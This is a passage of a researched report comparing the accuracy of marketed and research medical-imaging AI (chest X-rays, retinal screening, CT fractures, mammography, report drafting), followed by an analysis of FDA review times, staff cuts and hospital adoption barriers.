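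England expects a human grader to refer more than 85 percent of the patients who need it and to clear more than 80 percent of those who don't. Only Remidio met both standards. The second standard may be too strict for software that does the first round of grading, because a human grader checks its false alarms before any patient is sent to hospital. Six of the eight products also had a second cutoff, meant to pick out more severe disease, which flagged fewer people both with and without referable disease. The same product can therefore have two quite different sensitivities, depending on which cutoff is used.

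A 2021 American study found a wider spread in sensitivity but a narrower one in specificity. Lee and colleagues tested seven retinopathy systems from five companies and measured sensitivities from 51.0 to 85.9 percent and specificities from 60.4 to 83.7 percent. The vendors asked the researchers not to name the products. Cleland, Tufail, Egan and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, compare this to publishing a cancer drug trial without naming the drug that worked. They argue that researchers should include only companies that agree to be named. Several of them also worked on the English study, which followed that rule.

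### Accuracy varies among authorized products

A CE mark or FDA clearance does not mean that one product can replace another. If the Sheffield hospital had replaced the most sensitive product with the least sensitive, it would have missed 41 more of the 72 visible cancers, even though both products were legally on sale.

The same spread makes it harder to show that authorized AI lags behind research. A research model with an AUC of 0.90 on the Sheffield X-rays would have scored above the weakest marketed product and below the strongest. Outperforming one authorized product is weak evidence that research is ahead unless that product is among the best on the market.

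The best product also depends on how the hospital will use it. Maiter and colleagues suggest high specificity for a hospital that sends flagged patients straight to CT, and high sensitivity for one that uses the software to prioritize its reading list or help radiologists notice more findings. The products' official roles also differ. NICE's *Information about the technologies* lists some chest X-ray tools that only mark findings and others that also sort cases by urgency, and it puts them in two risk classes.

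NICE had already judged the evidence too limited for routine use. Its *Recommendations* call for more research on 13 named products for suspected lung cancer in primary care patients, including products from all seven companies in the Sheffield test. Hospitals were buying these products anyway. The UK government had set aside £21 million in 2023 to help 12 imaging networks in England deploy AI, according to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*.

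### Limits of the comparisons

The Sheffield X-rays came from one hospital and one X-ray system. The eye images came from one screening service, although it used several approved cameras and served a very mixed population. The rankings could differ at another site, for instance if the products that do best on Sheffield's equipment do worse on older machines. Since six of the seven Sheffield products had no FDA clearance, the Sheffield results apply more to the European market than to the American one.

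Products also change. Maiter and colleagues tested specific versions, such as qXR 4.1 and Annalise 3.8, and had to use several versions of Rayscape. A company may have improved its software by the time a study appears, though some hospitals may still be running the tested version. Cleland and colleagues want researchers to repeat these comparisons as new products and versions come out.

Seventeen of the 25 companies invited to the eye study, including Google and Digital Diagnostics, did not take part. A company that expects a poor result has a reason to decline, so performance may well vary more across the full market than among the eight products tested. But a company may also decline because it doesn't sell in England or can't spare the engineers.

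Finally, the researchers tested the software on its own. Eye-screening software is planned for a similar use, doing the first round by itself, but most chest X-ray tools are meant to assist a radiologist. The radiologist can dismiss false alarms, which would help the least specific products, though Maiter and colleagues warn that even experienced radiologists may hesitate to overrule the software. A product that finds few cancers can also be useful if the radiologist would have missed them. In Sheffield, the least sensitive product found 15 cancers and the radiologists found 43, so together they might have found 43 to 58, depending on the overlap.

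## Marketed products compared with research models

A fair comparison of a marketed product with a research model uses the same patients, the same task and the same standard for who is ill. Neither system should have been trained on images from the hospital that supplies the test cases. Researchers also need to set the cutoffs so that both systems match on one measure, such as sensitivity, and then compare their false alarm rates. Both systems should be among the best of their kind, since marketed products vary widely in accuracy.

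Few studies come close to comparing marketed products and research models directly. Most claims about a gap between them rest on results from separate papers, and the way researchers test their own models can make a gap appear where there is none.

### Fractures on CT scans

*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this indirect kind. It pooled the results of 44 studies of software that looks for broken bones on CT scans. Working alone, commercial products found 77 percent of the patients with fractures, and non-commercial models found 88 percent. Specificity was almost the same, at 93 and 92 percent.

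A research model could appear better than a marketed product just because it was tested at the hospital where it was trained. Research teams often train and test a model on different scans from their own hospital. The scanners and settings are the same, and often so are the doctors who label the images, so the test is easier than it would be elsewhere. Suppose a research model finds 94 of 100 fractures at its own hospital but would find only 85 at another. A product that finds 85 at that other hospital performs equally well there, but its published score is nine points lower.

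This example uses the pooled sensitivities that Husarek and colleagues report for tests on internal data (94 percent) and external data (85 percent). They counted every test of a commercial product as external, since a company had developed the software elsewhere, while their figure for non-commercial models combines internal and external tests. They suggest this is one reason the commercial products did worse.

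However, nine of the 16 external tests were of commercial products. The external figure may be low because of those products and not because of the change of hospital. The review has no pooled figure for research models tested away from home, but it does list the results study by study, and from these we can calculate medians for each group. (One study that did not state where its test scans came from is left out.)

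| Software and place of testing | Tests | Median sensitivity | Median specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial products, external | 9 | 74% | 93% |
| Non-commercial models, external | 7 | 89% | 91% |
| Non-commercial models, at home | 12 | 88% | 87% |

In these studies, testing models at the hospitals where they were developed explains little of the gap, because research models tested at other hospitals did about as well. Such testing could still inflate results, since the two groups contain different models. Measuring how much performance a model loses at a new hospital would require testing the same model at both sites.

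The kind of fracture is a more likely explanation. All nine tests of commercial products were on the spine. Four were of Aidoc's C-Spine, which looks for neck fractures, and five were of two related products for compression fractures, in which a vertebra partly collapses. Only two of the seven external tests of research models were on the spine, and the others were on the ribs, face and skull. Across the whole review, software found 82 percent of patients with spine fractures and 92 percent of those with rib fractures. But nine of the 12 spine tests were of commercial products, so we can't easily tell whether spines are hard to read or the products are weak.

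Compression fractures are the only fracture type for which both marketed products and research models have external results. In two tests of research models, sensitivity was 94 and 81 percent, and specificity was 93 and 95 percent, respectively. In four of the five tests of commercial products, sensitivity was between 65 and 78 percent and specificity between 87 and 93 percent. In the fifth, sensitivity was 94 percent, but the product wrongly flagged more than a third of the patients without a fracture.

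This looks like a real gap, though a narrow one. The patients differed from test to test, and the same researcher, Nicolaes, led both research studies. Husarek and colleagues rated one of these studies at high risk of bias and noted that it had industry funding. When a paper covered several models, they used the one its authors considered most accurate, which favours the research models. Four of the five commercial tests were of HealthVCF, which is no longer on sale. The main literature search ended in June 2024, so these results compare research models with an early generation of products.

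Fracture software can also be compared by how much it helps doctors. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 studies in which doctors read scans with and without AI. Overall, sensitivity was 73 percent without AI and 87 percent with it. The gain was 10 percentage points with BoneView, Gleamer's commercial X-ray tool, and 14 points with other software.

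The group that Zhang and colleagues call "bespoke algorithms" in their results also includes commercial tools other than BoneView, as they later acknowledge, so this is not a clean comparison of a product with research models. The confidence intervals overlap (9 to 12 points for BoneView and 10 to 19 for the rest), and the gain depends heavily on the reader and the type of scan. Junior doctors gained 21 points and senior ones 10, and doctors gained more on CT and MRI than on X-rays. A four-point difference between the groups could easily come from the mix of readers and scans.

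### Breast cancer on mammograms

Research on mammograms comes much closer to the ideal test. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 20,187 Swedish screening examinations, none of which the developers had used for training. Doctors diagnosed cancer within two years of 741 of these examinations. One model was Transpara, the marketed detection product discussed above. Two others were publicly available: Mirai, an academic model that predicts a woman's future risk, and the winner of a 2023 RSNA detection challenge. The fourth was Transpara Risk, a research version of a risk model from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical.

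Transpara, the marketed product, did better than both public models. Its AUC for detecting cancer was 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the challenge winner and 0.88 for Mirai, which was not intended for this task. The researchers also set every model to 70.7 percent sensitivity, the level two radiologists reading together had achieved. At that setting, Transpara's specificity was 97.1 percent, so it would raise about 29 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Transpara Risk would raise about 60, and the challenge winner did not differ detectably from Transpara Risk.

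The lead came from invasive cancers. For cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the challenge winner had an AUC of 0.94, while Mirai and Transpara each had 0.95, although there were only 78 such cases.

The order changed for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. Transpara Risk, a research model, had the highest AUC, at 0.81. Mirai and the marketed Transpara both had 0.76, and the challenge winner had 0.72. The same company made Transpara Risk and Transpara, but it sells Transpara for detecting cancer, not for predicting risk.

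Wang and colleagues received no money from ScreenPoint, but their results have limits. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines between 2008 and 2016, and the public models were several years old when the study was published. A university or company may have a better research model, but nobody has tested it on the women in this study.

Other studies compared only how well models predict future cancer. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, ran Mirai and models from iCAD, Transpara and Google on 112,621 normal mammograms from two British screening sites. Of the women screened, 1,225 later developed cancer. The AUCs were 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65. If doctors had offered extra scans to the 4 percent of women with the highest scores, the best model would have picked out 20 percent of the future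 cancers and the worst 10 percent.

The researchers had agreed with the companies to publish the results under aliases, so we don't know which of the four models was Mirai. At best it led by 0.02, and at worst it trailed the leader by 0.07.

An earlier American comparison led by Arasu did name the models. According to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, a review of this research, Mirai had an AUC of 0.67 for predicting cancers over five years. ProFound, iCAD's commercial risk model, had 0.65, and three models built for detection had between 0.63 and 0.65. Mirai, the academic model, did slightly better than ProFound in this study but worse than a company's research version in the Swedish one, though neither difference is large.

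### Teeth

In a small dental study, a commercial tool outlined teeth more accurately than a research model but numbered fewer of them correctly. Adabdokht, Lagravere Vich and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a commercial intraoral auto-segmentation algorithm against expert-annotated clinical data*, compared the tool with their own model on 126 scans of patients' mouths. The commercial tool's median overlap with the experts' outlines was 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the research model, where 1 is a perfect match. The commercial tool numbered 83 percent of teeth correctly, compared with 92 percent for the research model.

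The researchers had trained their model on just 80 scans and designed it to be easy to inspect, so it hardly represents the best research models. The company that makes the commercial tool was one of the institutions behind the paper.

### Drafting chest X-ray reports

For some tasks there is a research model but no product to compare it with. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had five models draft reports on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients. Three assessors then rated each draft, and each report that a radiologist had written at the time, which makes 1,434 ratings for every model and for the radiologists. Adding up the results for men and women gives these shares of the ratings:

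| Who or what wrote the report | Usable after minor edits at most | Usable as written | Serious and unacceptable miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 85% | 58% | 5% |
| Radiologists | 74% | 44% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 71% | 43% | 17% |
| MAIRA-2 | 66% | 37% | 25% |
| MedVersa | 64% | 40% | 26% |
| Lingshu | 41% | 25% | 43% |

AIRead, the only model whose parameters are not public, did better than the radiologists on all three measures. Its developers started with about 14 million chest X-rays and their reports, mostly from Korea and the United States. It is for research only, and no regulator has authorized it.

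Radiologists still in training had written three quarters of the human reports, but AIRead also outperformed the board-certified radiologists. The assessors judged its reports usable with no more than minor edits in 85 percent of ratings, compared with 72 percent for the board-certified radiologists' reports. However, the assessors often disagreed, which weakens the result. Their agreement on whether AIRead's reports were acceptable was not far above chance, with a kappa of 0.21. The models also received only a single frontal image and no patient history, whereas a radiologist would normally have more information.

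According to Mesko, no authorized device used generative AI as of September 2026, so research models could write such drafts but no authorized product could. Research models shouldn't be treated as one group, however. In the same test, AIRead would have avoided most of the radiologists' serious misses, while Lingshu would have made three times as many as the radiologists did.

### Foundation models for chest X-rays

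MedGemma, MedVersa and Lingshu are medical *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Most marketed products use older, narrower networks, so one might expect foundation models to be more accurate. Xu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (2025) on eight research models: five foundation models and three of the older kind.

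The type of model mattered less than how its developers had trained it. On 11 findings that all eight models covered, the two best foundation models had average AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87, and the best older network, DenseNet, had 0.81. But the other three foundation models had between 0.70 and 0.75, lower than both DenseNet and ResNet, a common design from 2015.

The best model, MAVL, also did well on images from Chinese hospitals that its developers had never seen, with an AUC of 0.98 for collapsed lungs. Its AUC for pneumonia was lower in children (0.81) than in adults (0.95) because all eight models had been trained only on adults' X-rays. Unlike a device maker, the developer of a published model does not have to state in indications for use whether it is meant for children.

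Xu and colleagues included no authorized product, and the head-to-head tests of marketed chest X-ray software described earlier included no foundation model. For collapsed lungs, pneumonia and most other chest findings, nobody has published a direct comparison large enough to show whether research models outperform marketed products.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind popular chatbots, can also interpret medical images, although their developers didn't build them for this. Their results have changed so quickly that a score is hard to interpret without the date of the test.

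In August 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 50 deliberately difficult cases, each an image with one correct diagnosis. Radiologists scored 83 percent, trainees 45 percent and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30 percent. Three months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51 percent on the same cases.

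A new version of the exam in 2026 tested 16 models on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed nearly as many cases correctly as the human experts. On the main score, which also takes confidence into account, the experts earned 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, earned 758.

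The two results differ because of how the exam scores wrong answers. A correct diagnosis given with full confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that answers 100 cases with full confidence and gets 60 right scores 20 cases' worth of points (60 minus 40), while one that gets 50 right and declines the other 50 scores 50. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often, especially open models and those built for medicine, which tried nearly every case and were often wrong.

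A confident wrong answer can do harm because a doctor is more likely to act on it. But the exam doesn't measure whether research models are better or worse than marketed products, because most marketed products detect only a short list of findings and couldn't take it.

The exam also gives each model an image that somebody has already picked out, which is easier than searching a whole scan. *ABRA*, a benchmark from May 2026, tested models on the kind of image viewer that radiologists use and found that they could operate it but usually couldn't find lesions on their own. When given the correct findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked up the scans correctly in all cases and GPT-5.4 in 98 percent. When they had to find the lesions themselves, they succeeded in 2 and 3 percent of cases, respectively. The best model on this task, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 25 percent.

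### The lung nodule test

Another 2026 result seems to show that AI is nearly useless for finding lung nodules. Researchers at Kobe University tested six vision-language models, which take an image and produce text, on 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which had a nodule confirmed by CT. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports that the most sensitive model found 27 percent of the nodules and the least sensitive found one nodule.

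| Model | Year of release | Nodules found | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 2024 | 27% | 29% |
| RadVLM | 2025 | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 2025 | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| MedGemma-4b-it | 2025 | 5% | 0% |
| CheXpert Plus | 2024 | 0.6% | 4% |

LLaVA-Rad flagged healthy patients slightly more often than patients with nodules, so its flags did not help identify who had nodules, even though it appeared to perform best. RadVLM and MedGemma found few nodules but produced no false positives.

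These models are a poor guide to what AI could do in 2026. All were at least several months old when the study appeared in August, half dated from 2024, and GPT-4o-mini was a cheap, small model even when it was new. None of the models was asked about nodules, either. Five received a general request for a concise report, and the sixth received no text. A model that noticed a nodule but left it out of a short report would have counted as missing it.

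The Kobe team did not run a dedicated nodule detector on these images. Specialized software would probably have done much better than the six models, since four of seven marketed nodule products beat radiologists in the test by van Leeuwen and colleagues. If so, marketed products are well ahead of these models, though not necessarily of newer and larger ones.

Studies of outdated models are common in medicine. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched the medical literature for studies of language models and measured how old the newest model named in each study was at publication. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. A doctor who learns about general-purpose AI from medical journals will therefore tend to underestimate it. Benchmark results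 from computer scientists are newer but less informative about patients.

### Where there is a gap

| Task | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal compression fractures on CT | External tests, different patients | Research models probably ahead of older products |
| Other fractures on CT | No like-for-like tests | Unmeasured |
| Detecting breast cancer on mammograms | Same patients | Marketed product ahead of public models |
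| Predicting later breast cancer | Same patients | Small differences, in both directions |
| Collapsed lungs, pneumonia and other chest findings | Research models and products tested separately | Unmeasured |
| Drafting chest X-ray reports | Same patients, but no authorized product | Available only in research |

The clearest advantage of research models is the range of tasks they can do, such as drafting whole reports. For the narrow tasks that products already perform, there is little evidence of a large gap in accuracy, and the product did better in the best test available. That test covered only one product and one kind of cancer screening, so its result may not apply to the hundreds of authorized tools that nobody has tested against alternatives.

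These comparisons may also miss some of the best models, because outside researchers can usually test only public models and products whose makers cooperate. Companies that sell devices also do research, as with Transpara Risk. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the device maker Harrison.ai, describes a foundation model that drafts reports from images, earlier scans and clinical information. The gap that matters to a patient may be between a company's research models and the products it sells.

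### Why a benchmark score is not a product

A high score doesn't always mean that a model used the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes systems that answered some questions about chest X-rays correctly without the picture. The wording of a question can help a system guess the answer. For example, a question about which side the fluid is on suggests that there is fluid, and a guess between left and right will often be correct. On a balanced set of questions, three radiologists were more accurate than every system.

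A low score can also be misleading. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for checking AI-written reports finding by finding, ranked research models that write CT reports below a fixed template that describes every scan as normal. The template would be useless to a hospital because it misses every abnormality, but it never invents one, so a model that makes both kinds of error can score lower.

The choice of test questions and the expected wording also affect the ranking. Harrison.ai compared its own model with general-purpose ones on 497 questions that clinicians at the company helped write. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came last on one measure, with 31.9 percent. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* acknowledges that this may have been because the model's answers didn't follow the usual radiology format. Some of the cases came from a public teaching archive that the US National Library of Medicine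 has since withdrawn, which makes the comparison harder for others to repeat.

Even a model that reads X-rays better than any marketed product would need more work before a hospital could use it. To turn it into an alarm for collapsed lungs, a company would have to choose a cutoff, connect the software to the hospital's systems, decide what happens when an image is too poor to read, and test all of this on the intended patients. It would also have to keep the model from changing, which is difficult if the model runs on another company's servers, because the supplier may update or withdraw it. *RadMatch* used an open model for its scoring that performed about as well as the best commercial ones, partly because its version could be fixed and it could run inside the hospital.

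## Review times and the arrival of newer kinds of model

To turn a research model into a hospital tool, a company develops the model, tests it on scans from several hospitals and prepares a file for FDA review. After authorization, a hospital still has to choose, pay for and install the product. Regular public statistics cover only the time a file spends under review, so evidence about the other stages comes from individual products.

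IDx-DR, a product that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, has an unusually complete record of dates. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, enrolled 900 patients in its main trial in the first seven months of 2017. It sent the FDA a De Novo request in January 2018 and received authorization in April. American doctors did not get a billing code specific to this kind of test until January 2021. FDA review took about three months of the four years between the start of the trial and the billing code. The FDA had given the product priority, though, so most companies should expect a longer review.

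### FDA days and total days

The FDA reports two durations. *FDA days* count the time a file is under review at the agency. If reviewers need more information, they can put the file on hold, and the count stops until the company answers. *Total days* also include time on hold.

Suppose the maker of a collapsed-lung detector files a 510(k). On day 55, the FDA asks for results on portable X-rays. The company needs 72 days to collect and analyze them, and the FDA clears the device 23 days after getting the answer. The review takes 78 FDA days, but clearance comes 150 days after filing.

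These are close to the real averages for radiology. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives results up to June 30, 2026, grouped by the fiscal year in which companies filed. Fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025.

| Type of file and fiscal year | Files decided | FDA days | Company days | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology 510(k), 2023 | 445 | 72 | 64 | 135 |
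| Radiology 510(k), 2024 | 422 | 75 | 67 | 142 |
| Radiology 510(k), 2025 | 461 | 78 | 72 | 150 |
| All 510(k), 2025 | 3,377 | 76 | 66 | 141 |
| All De Novo, 2025 | 50 | 132 | 146 | 278 |

The radiology office also reviews scanners and other equipment without AI, so its figures only approximate review times for AI software. Review times also vary widely. A fifth of the radiology 510(k)s from 2025 took 86 days or less, and a fifth took 231 or more. About four in five of these submissions spent at least a week on hold.

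The FDA has promised to decide 95 percent of 510(k)s within 90 FDA days. The radiology office met that limit for every file it decided from these three years, yet companies waited an average of four and a half to five months. The agency and the industry also share a goal for total time, including holds. For 510(k)s filed in fiscal 2024, that goal was an average of 124 days, and they missed it, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

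A submission may be on hold because the company left out an obvious test or because a reviewer asked for one that adds little, so not all the days on hold are the company's fault. The statistics don't distinguish between the two cases. The dispute over lighter review is partly about how much of this time is avoidable.

The average for radiology files from fiscal 2026, 97 total days, is much lower than for earlier years because many of the slower files are still undecided. By the end of June the office had decided only 152 of the 339 files it had accepted, and quick files finish first. The average will rise as the office decides the slower ones.

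Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, counted 295 clearances of AI devices in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025), with a median review time of 142 days and a mean of 150. It presents this as the full year, but its monthly figures reach 295 at the end of November. It also used AI to identify the devices and warns that it may have missed some. Still, 72 percent of the devices were in radiology, and the mean matches the FDA's own figure for its radiology office. Five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the review time for a typical AI device.

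New types of device wait longer for a decision and are less likely to be authorized. The FDA accepted 155 De Novo requests from fiscal 2023 and 2024 for review and granted 66, or 43 percent. Over the same two years, it cleared 91 percent of the radiology 510(k)s it had accepted. A company with a new type of device may do better to wait until a competitor's is authorized and then use that device as its predicate.

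These figures exclude the time many companies spend seeking advice before filing. A company can ask the FDA whether its planned tests will be enough, and the agency aims to reply in writing within 70 days. If the company waits for the reply before collecting scans, that wait is also a regulatory delay.

### The loss of review staff

According to the FDA, the average 510(k) took 104 hours of staff time in fiscal 2025, or thirteen working days for one person. The average file was under review for 76 days, so it probably spent much of that time waiting for a reviewer, and a smaller staff could make that wait longer.

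The Trump administration cut the FDA's workforce twice in early 2025. Industry sources estimated that the February cuts affected 230 to 240 people at the device center, which had 2,230 employees in 2023, according to BioPharma Dive. Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* reported that those affected included AI researchers who help evaluate imaging devices. The agency later recalled many of the dismissed staff. In April about 200 more people at the center lost their jobs, mostly administrative staff, according to Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers*.

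Others then left by choice. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that the FDA as a whole lost about 21 percent of its workforce between September 2024 and January 2026. The government did not give the publication a figure for the device center.

The best available measure of review capacity fell much less. According to the FDA's report to Congress, the office that evaluates devices used the equivalent of 1,197 full-time staff in fiscal 2024 and 1,176 in fiscal 2025, a fall of 2 percent. This probably understates the loss, because the 2025 figure includes several months before the cuts and counts a new recruit the same as a reviewer with twenty years' experience. A former official told MedTech Dive that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training.

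Inexperience can delay companies in ways that review statistics don't capture. One lawyer said a client had asked the FDA how to analyze an AI product's performance, and a year later the agency changed its expectations. If a company has to repeat a test because of such a change, the delay comes before it files and the review period begins.

The measured slowdown is modest so far. Total time for radiology 510(k)s rose by eight days between the 2024 and 2025 files, but it had risen by seven days the year before, when the FDA made most of its decisions before the cuts. The average for all devices fell from 144 to 141 days, though 98 files from 2025 were still open. A newer analysis by the investment bank BTIG groups devices by decision date. It found that 510(k) clearances in the first half of 2026 took about 156 days on average, a week longer than before, and that De Novo times had grown by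 about 8 percent (MedTech Dive, 2026).

The device center also authorized 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 the year before, while submissions grew, MedTech Dive reported. The remaining staff may be keeping up only by working harder, and several current and former staff doubt this can last. In October 2026, device officials said they were focused on restaffing, according to *Tarver*, a news report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. A draft agreement with the industry would lower the total-time goal for 510(k)s from 128 to 112 days between 2028 and 2032, but it sets no specific hiring goals, according to MedTech Dive.

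### From publication to authorization

A five-month review could be most of the delay or a small part of it, depending on how long the other steps take. We can roughly estimate the total delay by comparing the date researchers published an early example of a method with the date the FDA authorized a product of that kind.

In May 2019, Yala and colleagues published a forerunner of Mirai, an academic model of breast cancer risk. One of the researchers, the radiologist Connie Lehman, later founded Clairity. The FDA authorized the company's risk model, Clairity Breast, through the De Novo route in May 2025.

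**Foundation models for chest X-rays.** CheXzero, published in September 2022, was an early model that learned from chest X-rays and their written reports, without needing doctors to label each image. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) calls it one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model. Aidoc had announced the clearance of a foundation-model rib fracture tool for CT scans in early 2025.

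DeepHealth's model is new, but the product does much the same job as older ones, which makes it easier to find a predicate. It marks four categories of finding, including nodules and collapsed lungs, and leaves the interpretation to the radiologist. European hospitals were already using the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year, so at least part of the American delay came after the model was good enough to sell. That could reflect when DeepHealth chose to file as well as how long the FDA took.

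In December 2022, Google researchers described Med-PaLM, a language model that answered medical questions of the kind people type into search engines. Three years later, in December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an assistant that uses a language model to talk with patients. This appears to conflict with Mesko's finding that no authorized device used generative AI as of September 2026. The disagreement may be about definitions, since a language model can handle the conversation while fixed rules decide what the patient should do.

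Comp2Comp is free software from Stanford University that takes measurements from CT scans done for other reasons. Its developers first described it in February 2023. Rao, Jensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Comp2Comp* that the FDA cleared the software's bone density module on April 8, 2025, and its abdominal aorta module on July 1.

The developers took the modules through the FDA with the help of Bunkerhill Health, a company that put them through its quality system and also markets them. The models were not changed, so the authorized versions are the same as the research versions, and anyone can inspect the code. Comp2Comp as a whole is not cleared.

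Both file numbers begin with 24, which means the FDA received the files in 2024, so its review took at least six months for the artery module and at least three for the bone density module. The FDA numbers files in order through the year, and the bone density file was number 2,295 out of nearly 4,000, which suggests that it was filed around August and reviewed in about eight months.

In November 2017, Jing, Xie and Xing published a model that writes chest X-ray reports, but no product of this kind had FDA authorization by early December 2026. Aidoc's First Read and a generative chest X-ray model from another product line both have Breakthrough designations, according to the headlines listed in Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026). A Breakthrough designation does not permit sales.

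The last column of the table shows the length of a review as a share of the whole interval. The lower figure uses the average review length for that type of file, and the higher one uses a review longer than about four in five others. Both include time on hold.

| Kind of model | Early publication | Authorized product | Interval | Share review could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer risk from mammograms | May 2019 | Clairity Breast, May 2025 | 72 months | 13–15% |
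| Foundation model for chest X-rays | September 2022 | Chest XRay, September 2026 | 48 months | 10–16% |
| Language model for patients | December 2022 | UpDoc, December 2025 | 36 months | 13–22% |
| Measurements from CT scans | February 2023 | Comp2Comp bone density module, April 2025 | 26 months | 19–29% |
| Drafting chest X-ray reports | November 2017 | None | Over 9 years so far | Unknown |

In the four completed cases, even a slow review accounts for less than a third of the interval. The rest went to activities such as improving the model, collecting data, raising money and deciding whether the product was worth selling.

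These percentages depend heavily on the starting date. If we count breast cancer risk from January 2021, when the Mirai paper appeared, the interval falls to 52 months and the share rises to between 18 and 21 percent. The first paper on a method rarely describes something a hospital could use, and hospitals certainly couldn't have used the early report-writing models. Patients lose nothing from a delay until the model is good enough to help them. If we could measure from that point, review would account for more of the wait, perhaps most of it for some products.

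Preparing for FDA review also takes time before the file is submitted. For the artery module, the Comp2Comp team collected 258 scans from four outside institutions and had three radiologists measure each one. For the bone density module, they compared the software with dedicated bone density scans in 371 patients. The FDA wanted evidence like this, but a careful hospital would want it too. Of this work, only the part done solely for the FDA counts as regulatory delay, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

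Uncertainty about the rules could have a similar effect. The FDA was still asking for views on how to assess generative AI in August 2026, and some legal experts questioned its authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. A company that doesn't know what evidence the agency will accept has a reason to put off an expensive trial. This might partly explain why report-drafting software has no authorization yet, but the performance of most published models is another reason.

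The average review time of five months matters more for some models than for others. On the RadLE exam, the best general-purpose model of November 2025 scored far higher than the best one from that August. A product based on the August model would have been out of date before an average review ended, and later versions may need their own review.

### Purchase, payment and installation

Authorization lets a company sell its product, but a hospital may take years to buy it. Rao and colleagues name high costs and complicated logistics as obstacles. Before a hospital installs a product, its staff have to check the clinical evidence, the price, the contract and the risk of a cyberattack. Many hospitals devise their own tests because they can't examine the code or the full validation data. Even after these checks, the product may bring no clinical benefit.

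Payment is often the harder problem. In the United States, a hospital generally receives the same fee for a chest X-ray whether or not software helped to read it. A collapsed-lung detector must therefore pay for itself in another way, such as by saving radiologists' time. Much of the benefit goes to patients and insurers rather than to the hospital that pays for the software.

Insurance records suggest that few products have overcome this. An analysis of US claims from 2018 to mid-2023, published in *NEJM AI*, found only two uses of AI with more than 10,000 claims each: assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic eye disease. The analysis counted only AI with its own billing code, so it missed tools that hospitals pay for from their general budgets. It also measured how much doctors used the products, not how long hospitals took to adopt them. There seem to be no national figures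 on the time from authorization to routine use.

If hospitals are slow to buy the products already on sale, faster review would help fewer patients than the number of authorizations suggests. A company that expects slow sales also has less reason to pay for trials and an FDA application, so poor payment can keep a good research model from reaching the agency. Free software such as Comp2Comp removes one obstacle by letting a hospital test the models on its own scans before committing to a clinical pilot.

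### How models reach clinicians without clearance

Some of the newest models reach doctors without FDA review, under the federal exemption for software that advises health professionals. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, so developers had an incentive to list several options even when only one made sense. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

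A developer can therefore give doctors a language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a treatment, provided the model explains its reasons well enough for the doctor to judge them. The developer can replace that model with a better one the next day. But the developer would need authorization to sell software that looks for a collapsed lung on an X-ray, because the exemption does not cover image analysis. Many tools that advise patients directly would also need authorization, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

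This difference may explain why a radiologist might have a 2026 language model for questions about treatment and a much older network for marking X-rays in the same hospital. A language model that summarizes findings the radiologist has already dictated can fall outside device review because it works only with text. First Read drafts its text from the image, so it can't go on sale without authorization.

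Doctors can also ask general-purpose chatbots about patients, because the companies that sell these chatbots have not given them a medical intended use and the FDA does not regulate how doctors practice medicine. Doctors get the latest model at once, so there is no regulatory delay to measure. But the model has no authorized indications and often no published test on similar patients, so the evidence gap may be larger than for a cleared device.

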